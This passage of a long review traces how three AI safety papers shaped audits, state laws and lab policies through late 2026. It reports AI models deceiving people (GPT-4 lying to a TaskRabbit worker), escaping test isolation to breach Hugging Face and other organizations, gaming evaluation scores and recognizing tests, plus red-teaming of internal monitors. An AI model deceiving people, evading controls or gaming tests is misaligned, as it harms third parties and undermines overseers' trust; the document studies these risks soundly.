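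Only 14 of the workshop's 35 attendees chose to help write the report. Five corresponding authors managed the draft: Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, and Jasmine Wang of the Montreal research institute Mila, who had done part of the work while at OpenAI. After the first round of writing and editing, the organizers looked for new authors with expertise that the workshop had lacked. The final report lists 59 authors from 30 organizations, and about three quarters of the authors are not on the list of attendees.

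Specialists drafted the sections in their fields and revised them as comments came in. Outside reviewers read parts of the report, but nobody formally peer-reviewed the whole. This is a reasonable way to cover cryptography, chip design and competition law in one document, but probably few authors could vouch for all of it, which may be why they included the disclaimer about endorsement.

The organizers had planned to write about trust in AI development, but even with the new authors they lacked the expertise to cover all of it. They gradually narrowed the report to verifiable claims, especially in response to outside reviewers. As a result, it leaves out much that people might want from a trustworthy company. A developer could make only true statements and still have bad aims, or give no say to the people its products affect.

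According to the report, fewer than a third of the workshop's participants were women, and none were trans or non-binary. People of color were under-represented, especially women of color, many of whom had relevant expertise. The report also wishes there had been more people from low-income communities, more people with disabilities, and more variety in geography, politics, philosophy and religion. People from marginalized communities might have chosen different claims to verify, since the report says these communities often suffer most from the harms of AI.

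### Third-party audits in 2026

Of the report's recommendations, auditing has the best-documented connection to later work, because Brundage kept working on it. After leaving OpenAI, he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that tries to make outside audits of leading AI developers effective and universal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage refers readers to the 2020 report for "clues to the vision" behind the institute. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the report, advises the institute. AVERI launched with a long paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Two more of the report's co-authors, Girish Sastry and Markus Anderljung, contributed to it.

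The 2020 report recommended that a coalition set up a task force on how to conduct and fund audits. AVERI comes close to this. It studies methods, builds tools and plans pilot audits, but being an auditor is not its main aim. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former employees of the leading labs, and Brundage says that no donor provides most of its money. Standards are at an early stage. AVERI staff helped write one, AEF-1, which Brundage describes as a "bronze standard". According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about the launch, there were still no standards for auditing AI safety and security.

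Illinois decided to require audits anyway, under Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, by the law firm Hunton, calls it the first state law to mandate annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The audit requirement starts in 2028 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework, and the auditor checks whether they comply with it. Summaries of the audits, with sensitive material removed, will be public. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full reports, though Hunton's wording suggests they may get only the redacted version.

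The arrangement is close to what was proposed in the 2020 report, since a developer makes written commitments and an outsider checks them. Its weakness is that the developer also drafts the commitments. The law requires a framework to cover certain topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets the company define those thresholds. A vague framework would be easier to comply with than a precise one.

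The audit clause was controversial for a different reason. As CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet was right that national standards were missing, but the 2028 start gives auditors some time to develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House 110 to 0. Penalties can reach $3 million per violation, less than 0.6% of annual revenue for any company the audit clause covers.

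California has started by regulating AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes. Under one, from January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell audits of whether an AI system's internal controls meet state law. They may not have a financial interest that would impair their judgment, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client company for the subject of the audit. The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires a developer to get an audit, though having one may reduce its legal liability. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

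California does require companion chatbot operators to get independent child-safety audits under SB 1119, another law from the same month, according to *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (Mondaq).

At the federal level, a voluntary agreement has so far taken the place of a law. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covered in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Under the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", so the company again sets the standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes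 that the text names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, which is the kind of contact between rivals that the 2020 report's appendix on antitrust law discusses. A federal task force created on 4 October is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

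These laws and the accord are much harder to connect to the 2020 report than AVERI is. Illinois legislators modeled their bill on laws that New York and California had passed in 2025. SB 813 looks rather like the regulatory market, because the state gives credentials to private bodies that then do the checking. But Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says it puts into law a main recommendation of the governor's expert committee on AI, as La Nación reported in *Oficial y confirmado*. Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI, had also already proposed the regulatory market in a separate paper a few months before the 2020 report. Crowell & Moring place the accord amid growing concern about the safety of AI models and calls for regulation, which is enough to explain its timing.

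### The other nine recommendations

The table shows the state of all ten recommendations in late 2026. "Not shown" in the last column means that the later work matches the recommendation, but evidence that the recommendation led to it is lacking.

| What the 2020 report recommended | Where it stands in late 2026 | Link to the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A coalition sets up a task force on third-party audits | Largely taken up by AVERI. Illinois requires audits from 2028, but standards are immature | Shown for AVERI, not for the laws or the accord |
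| 2. Developers run red-team exercises and share methods | Common practice. Business Standard lists red teaming among the things AI developers already do | Not shown. Some labs had red teams before 2020 |
| 3. Developers pilot bounties for bias and safety problems | Piloted. Twitter ran a bias bounty in 2021, and Anthropic began paying outsiders for jailbreaks in 2024 | Not shown. One of the authors had proposed bias bounties in 2018 |
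| 4. Developers share more about AI incidents | Partly replaced by legal duties to report to the state | Not shown. The Partnership on AI was already building an incident database |
| 5. Standards bodies develop audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI | In progress. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but the duty does not yet apply | Not shown |
| 6. Developers and funders support interpretability research | An active field at labs and universities, with many basic questions still open | Not shown. Google and OpenAI were publishing such work before 2020 |
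| 7. Developers build and share privacy tools, with common measures of performance | Tools exist, at a cost in quality. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy | Not shown |
| 8. Industry and academia develop security features for AI chips | Available commercially. Nvidia announced secure processing for its H100 chip in 2022 | Not shown |
| 9. A lab measures the computing power behind one project in great detail | Measurement now has legal consequences, but methods still vary | Not shown |
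| 10. Governments fund more computing power for academics | Under way. A US pilot, the National AI Research Resource, began in 2024 | Not shown. Others had already made the proposal |

The report proposed incident reporting as a way for developers to learn from each other's failures, but reporting has since moved in a different direction. California's 2025 law requires certain developers to report serious incidents (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, CBS News). In Illinois, developers will report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents there include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a controlled test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such reports may help the state respond, but other labs would learn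 from them only if the state shared the lessons.

Computing power has become more important to regulation than the report's authors could have expected. They suggested that one or more labs try measuring it in detail and report whether others could adopt the method. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The article cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The old problem of deciding what counts as an operation therefore affects who has to obey the law. A developer close to a threshold would have an incentive to count in whatever way keeps it below.

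Secure hardware has changed a great deal since the report. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues cited a test in which a small image classifier was trained inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes, compared with 12.3 outside it, and accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%. The specialized chips that large models needed had no such protection, and the authors worried that designing it anew for each generation of chips would cost too much. Nvidia has since built it into its main AI chips. It had commercial reasons to do so regardless of the report, because banks and hospitals want to process confidential data on rented machines.

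## Model evaluation for extreme risks (2023)

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked how a developer could support its claims with evidence. Three years later, Shevlane and colleagues focused on evidence from testing the model, and on whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe.

Google DeepMind led the work and employed ten of the 21 authors, including Toby Shevlane, the first author. Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo came from OpenAI and Jack Clark from Anthropic. The other eight included Paul Christiano, by then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Six of the 21 had also co-written the 2020 report.

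The authors thank the participants of two events in February 2023, an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. Leung organized the workshop with Steven Adler, then also at OpenAI, and Anne le Roux. Although DeepMind led the paper, a competitor's staff helped run one of the meetings behind it. Unlike the 2020 report, the paper has no disclaimer about endorsement. Shevlane announced it on DeepMind's website on 25 May in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023).

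### What counts as extreme, and what to test for

Shevlane and colleagues call a risk extreme if the harm would be very large. Their examples include tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a war between states. Another example is "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse", though it would be hard to tell when that had happened.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" leaves out harm from models that perform their tasks poorly, because ordinary accuracy tests already cover it. It also leaves out risks that depend mainly on social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about them.

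"Model evaluation for extreme risks" argues that developers need to evaluate models for both dangerous capabilities and alignment. Training can produce abilities that nobody intended or foresaw, and some of those may be dangerous. A person could misuse them, or a misaligned model could use them without being asked. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities to look for.

| Capability | What a model with it could do |
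|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Find and exploit security flaws while avoiding detection |
| Deception | Make people believe false things, keep a lie consistent, pass for a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs and talk them into acts they would otherwise refuse |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use influence among many competing actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Get access to existing weapons or help build new ones |
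| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones to dangerous tasks |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in use, and know facts about itself and its developer |
| Self-proliferation | Escape its surroundings, earn money and run copies of itself elsewhere |

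A model doesn't need all nine capabilities to be dangerous, and a human accomplice can supply some of those it lacks. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" says the worst risks will probably come from combinations of capabilities, but leaves it to later research to identify which ones.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. For example, a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon would count as highly dangerous even if it refused every such request in testing. Its refusals would matter only when the developer decides whether to release it. Release would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

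The rule makes sense because good behavior is hard to prove. If a model misbehaves in a share q of conversations, its chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once q is above about 0.001. Passing every test therefore makes it fairly certain only that the model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 conversations. At a million conversations a day, nearly 1,000 could still go wrong. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't change its behavior when it notices a test.

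Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is easier than showing that it lacks one, since one clear success may be enough. If a test finds nothing, the evaluators may not have used the right prompt. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step.

### What a bad result should change

Shevlane and colleagues want test results to affect decisions about training, release, reporting and security. Before a large training run, the developer should test smaller and earlier models to try to predict what the new one will be able to do. It should test again at intervals during the run. If the results are worrying enough, it should delay or pause, look for the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues also advise companies not to promise customers or investors a release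 date for a model.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends releasing models gradually, starting on a small scale and expanding as evidence of safety builds up. Testing should continue after release because users find unexpected uses and developers update their products. Even a model used only by the company's own engineers may need testing before they use it, since a coding assistant could plant subtle flaws in their work.

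"Model evaluation for extreme risks" extends the 2020 report's recommendation to share incidents to cover worrying test results. It also suggests that developers show their risk assessments to outsiders before release and demonstrate dangerous model behavior to policymakers. On security, it says developers should guard against the model itself as well as against hackers and disloyal staff. They should isolate a risky model, tightly control its network access, monitor what it does, and be able to disable it quickly.

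The developer's own staff, who know the model best and have the fullest access to it, would do most of the early testing. Outside researchers and auditors would test it too. In a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" acknowledges that this blueprint is ambitious, and in 2023 hardly any of the outside auditors it relies on existed.

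### Hazards, and what to tell a rival

The paper lists six limitations of model evaluation. Most concern dangers that a test can miss, such as a route to disaster that nobody thought of or an ability that appears only in models larger than those tested. The last is that people may trust the results too much and release a dangerous model because it passed.

Testing can also cause harm. A published result may show an attacker what is possible, and techniques for drawing out a hidden ability may help someone exploit it. A mild case had already occurred. The creator of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model work through a task in steps, said the idea came partly from a description of ARC's tests in GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and risks at release. ARC's evaluation team acknowledged this in *Managing risks of our own work*, but thought somebody would soon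 have built such a program anyway.

A developer may also train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests without making them cleaner on the road. Unsafe models can also pass when developers don't cheat. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 90 are aligned, five are openly misaligned and five hide their misalignment. Tests eliminate the openly misaligned models, which cuts the misaligned share from 10% to about 5%, but they cannot catch the misaligned models that remain. If developers keep choosing training methods whose models pass, they may end up favoring methods that produce deceptive models.

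A model that does well on dangerous capability tests is probably capable in general, so a rival that sees the scores may realize it is falling behind and spend less time on safety. Shevlane and colleagues therefore sketch a policy for what developers should tell each other.

- They would promptly report unexpected or important alignment problems. By default they would describe the model's training only in outline, and give more detail if a particular class of methods was causing the problem.
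- They would report when a model passed certain dangerous capability thresholds, set high enough not to reveal much about its exact abilities. Further details would wait until release.

This division is sensible because a warning about a faulty training method helps a competitor avoid it without revealing much about how good the model is. But unlike the 2020 report, the sketch does not offer anonymity to a company that reports a failure. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share some information of this kind.

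### What the paper added to ARC's tests

ARC had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before the paper appeared. Shevlane and colleagues cite the account of those tests that ARC's evaluation team, later the independent non-profit METR, published on 17 March 2023.

In the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), Beth Barnes explained how her team tested models. Its threshold for danger was whether a model could plausibly copy itself to other computers and pay for them, assuming no human tried to stop it. The testers gave a model a task and some tools, watched where it failed, and asked whether slightly different tools would have let it succeed. GPT-4 had no good way to use the internet, so a person carried out its browsing instructions. Sometimes the testers corrected a fact the model had made up to see whether it could then finish the task. Once, GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit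 that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would help it with a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

These tests were limited because OpenAI did not let ARC train GPT-4 further, which might have brought out more of its abilities, and did not provide the final version. In a later study, summarized in *ARC Evals new report*, the team judged it highly unlikely that casual users could get these versions of GPT-4 or Claude close to the threshold without such training. According to the summary, training by the labs for other purposes could still raise the relevant abilities.

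Some of the paper's main recommendations were also part of ARC's thinking. Barnes wanted a lab to pass a safety evaluation before it built a much larger model, and she thought that using a model inside a company could be almost as risky as releasing it publicly. She commented on a draft of the paper, and Christiano co-wrote it, so ARC probably influenced the paper at least as much as the paper influenced ARC.

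The paper put such tests into a larger plan. ARC concentrated on models that might seize power and, in 2023, tested mostly for capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues covered more dangers, treated alignment as a separate thing to test, and connected the results to decisions a company has to make. The paper also had authors from three competing labs, so the plan was no longer only the idea of a small non-profit. One online commentator, in *DeepMind model evaluation for extreme risks*, called it "the first great public writeup on model evals", which seems fair for a paper whose contribution was to organize existing ideas.

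### From the paper to company policies

Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Both connect test results to precautions. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer takes a specified step, such as improving its security or pausing the training of more powerful models. Open Philanthropy calls such promises "if-then commitments". By February 2025, METR had collected safety policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

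The 2023 paper is most closely connected to later work at DeepMind. In March 2024, a team there including two of the paper's authors, Shevlane and Mary Phuong, tested Gemini models for persuasion and deception, cyberattack skills, self-proliferation and the ability to reason about themselves. The team reported early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May. The framework requires repeated testing for "critical capability levels" and precautions if a model reaches one, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*.

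Some of the authors took the same ideas to governments. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung, Leung, Jess Whittlestone and others asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities during and immediately after training. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and Leung became its chief technology officer. Christiano joined the American institute. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed safety commitments, and several governments' institutes agreed to share information about capability tests.

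The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further in some respects. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test their most capable models for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, to use outside evaluators in many cases, and to report serious incidents. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and Anderljung was vice-chair of another.

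The paper's blueprint had considerable uptake, and its authors carried out a good deal of it themselves. The paper's own effect is therefore hard to isolate, because people like Leung and Christiano would probably have worked on testing without it.

The tests developed more slowly than the policies that rely on them. Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Outside testing also depended on the companies' cooperation. Of the 11 reports from September 2024 to November 2025 in METR's *Evaluation reports*, eight came from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three covered Chinese models whose developers took no part. Barnes has said METR never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

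METR gained deeper access in 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring the agents it uses internally, and in October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with Redwood Research, another non-profit. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. This work is closer to what "Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed, since it covers what models do inside a company as well as what they can do at release.

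### When the tests caused harm

The 2023 paper lists harm during an evaluation as one hazard. Shevlane and colleagues pointed to the TaskRabbit episode and warned that a badly managed test of whether a model could spread itself might end with the model doing so.

ARC tried to prevent such accidents through close supervision. In the experiments it published later in 2023, a person approved every action a model took while browsing the web. ARC told testers to stop a run if the model was about to interact with someone who had not consented. If they wanted to see what would happen next, they played that person's part themselves.

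In July 2026 a much more serious accident happened at OpenAI. The company acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that several of its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards, which OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was to allow full testing of their cyber abilities.

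A test that leaves a model's safeguards on may miss what the model can do, so "Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends that evaluators try to bring out hidden abilities. But removing the safeguards makes the test more dangerous, so safety then depends on isolating the model. The paper recommends isolation too, along with tight control of network access and a rapid response if something goes wrong.

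OpenAI had a chance to respond earlier. A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity by the company's agents on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. This looks like the kind of failure Raji and Dobbe described, in which people do not use a safeguard they have.

Outside reviewers did not examine that decision. OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior, but asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Despite their 91-page report, the public depends on OpenAI's own account of the earlier warning.

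Other companies have made reports similar to OpenAI's. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Google and Meta have also described cases of models under test doing things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, though the consequences have not been significant so far. Carelessness by one team is not enough to explain similar reports from four companies.

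### Models that recognize tests

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that a model could notice it is being evaluated and behave well only during the evaluation. Anthropic found signs of this in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers that it suspected a test. In some of the company's experiments, the model misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion.

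The Hugging Face incident fits this worry less well. If METR is right that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, they broke the rules even though they recognized that they were being tested. Recognizing a test can evidently make a model behave worse if it prioritizes the score over appearing well behaved. Both problems make test results misleading, but a more realistic test would mainly help prevent models from pretending to behave well.

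In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, after testing it in a scenario modeled on a widely reported break-in. The model overstepped its limits in less than 1% of cases, compared with about 5% for its predecessor, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. That may be real progress, but OpenAI remains concerned that models can recognize tests, and the publicity around the break-in may make this test especially easy to recognize.

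### Thresholds and pauses in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds, High and Critical. The company may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. By 18 August it was rewriting its safety framework, and its new monitoring was adding about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the Critical threshold, the first it had placed at that level.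 The classification means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Two days later OpenAI released it. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed and describes stronger protections against harmful cyber use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, only to vetted customers, as reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

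This is roughly how the 2023 rule was supposed to work. OpenAI considered Astra more or less dangerous based on its abilities, then decided whether to release it based on the safeguards. But under the framework, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice of an internal safety group, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI chose the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided which protections were good enough.

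In late September, the company also paused training of its most powerful models after further incidents with agents, without waiting for a new threshold. It was the second pause in three months. The company resumed training in October with stronger protections and with the models disconnected from the internet, The Insider reports.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this commitment, and the company said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as the news site Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. A company could defend the change by arguing that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody less careful. But a bad test result is no longer enough to trigger a pause, because the decision also depends on how close the competition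 is. The policy changed because of competitive pressure, which Shevlane and colleagues had listed as a hazard.

Anthropic now also publishes safety goals with target dates. One was to develop an internal method that could match all the outside participants in its bounty program combined at finding jailbreaks for the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, ahead of schedule. Such goals are easy to check, but they do not cover what happens if a model turns out to be too dangerous.

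On 30 November 2026, Anthropic suspended the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and build more secure computing systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security risk had prompted the delay. He also said the company would extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied with its progress, Tahiti Infos reports.

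*Model evaluation for extreme risks* raised concerns about promises to investors, and Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before it announced a pause in releasing its next model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence about what a longer pause would cost.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

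On the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share. Amodei wants legislation. According to Scripps News, his proposals would extend risk assessments to models that labs use only internally and require testing by government agencies or third parties. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote, had suggested much the same in 2023.

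## Open problems in mechanistic interpretability (2025)

A behavioral test can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers who could read the model's internal workings would have a second source of evidence, because they could look for dangerous reasoning directly instead of waiting for the model to act on it. In late January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues published a long review of the unsolved problems that prevented this.

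### How Apollo put it together

Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for deception, produced the review for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization that paid for it. Lee Sharkey, one of Apollo's founders, managed the work. Six of the 29 authors were at Apollo. Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Jeff Wu listed Anthropic as their affiliation, though Wu did his part before joining. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind. The other 18 came from universities such as MIT and Harvard, and from smaller organizations such as EleutherAI and Goodfire.

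The statement of contributions credits Sharkey with coordination but does not list who wrote each section, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic and DeepMind staff wrote the criticism of methods their own teams had helped develop.

In their announcement, Sharkey and colleagues described the review as Apollo's synthesis of the authors' views and warned that it did not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author or institution. The 2020 report's disclaimer exempted five corresponding authors, but under this one no author, including Sharkey, had to agree with the whole text. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025, no longer has the note beneath its abstract.

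### Methods, applications and society

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding how a network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

Problems of method, which concern how to get such knowledge, take up about 18 pages of the journal version. Applications take up eight pages and include monitoring a model for dangerous reasoning, editing its behavior, and predicting what it will do in unfamiliar situations. A more unusual application is "microscope AI", which means studying a model to learn something about the world that people don't yet know, such as studying a protein-folding program to learn about proteins. The last three pages or so cover the social setting, including how governments could use technical progress and what philosophical problems the field faces.

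In concept-based interpretability, researchers choose a human concept, such as harmful intent, and look for the part of the network that represents it. In reverse engineering, they start with the network's parts and try to work out what each one does. Reverse engineering is necessary because a network may not use human concepts at all. Researchers had to take apart one small trained model to discover that it had learned to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves.

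Reverse engineering involves splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking whether the proposal is right.

### Breaking a network into parts

As a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each neuron contributes one number. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a model by studying its neurons one at a time.

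The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several concepts is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts with the directions a = (1, 0), b = (−½, √3/2) and c = (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron would then respond to all three concepts.

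Multiplying the activations by a concept's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives the reading for that concept. If only a is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. Treating negative readings as zero gives the right answer. If a and b are both present, the activations add up to (½, √3/2), and the readings for a and b are each ½ instead of 1. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and every reading is zero. The scheme works only if concepts are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

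Older statistical methods cannot find more directions than there are neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* can. It is a small second network that takes the activations x and computes a longer list, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations as x̂ = Df + c. Each entry in f is called a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction. In the standard version, training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize

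‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The designer chooses the penalty's weight, λ. After training, a researcher can look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and guess what it represents.

Many latents seem to have a clear meaning, but the autoencoders reconstruct activations poorly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A larger autoencoder makes smaller errors but needs more computing power, and in the extreme case it would have a separate latent for every example and explain nothing.

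The sparsity penalty can also produce misleading latents. Suppose that "weapon" and "pistol" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a text about pistols contains both at strength 1. Two accurate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a pistol latent that includes the weapon direction, and a weapon latent that does not activate for pistols. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it would cause a monitor that relies on the weapon latent to miss every pistol.

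The latents also depend on the autoencoder's training data. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. This is a problem for a method meant to reveal the network's basic units. Another objection is that an autoencoder describes the activations, the inputs and outputs of the network's mechanisms, without explaining the mechanisms themselves.

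These might be engineering problems, but Sharkey and colleagues also point out that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, which is what a latent is supposed to capture. Without one, it is hard to say what a correct decomposition would look like.

### Checking that an explanation is true

If the texts that most strongly activate a latent are all about wolves, a researcher may label it "wolf". But the label is only a hypothesis, and the latent may instead respond to snow or to predators in general.

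Sharkey and colleagues describe several ways to test such a hypothesis. The simplest is to use the label to predict when the latent will be active on new texts. A correct prediction shows a correlation, but the network may carry information about wolves without using it. Researchers can therefore intervene, for example by switching the latent off and checking whether the model's answers about wolves get worse. They can also try to use the explanation for a practical task, ideally one where they can compare the results with those of other methods.

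Researchers can also test a method on a network built so that its workings are already known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data whose true features they had chosen. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. A method that fails where the answer is known deserves less trust when it produces plausible-looking results elsewhere, although artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter.

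### Compared with the 2023 list on human feedback

Stephen Casper of MIT, who co-wrote the interpretability review, had earlier led a similar survey with Xander Davies and others, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). It is organised by the steps of the method, from collecting people's judgements to training the final system.

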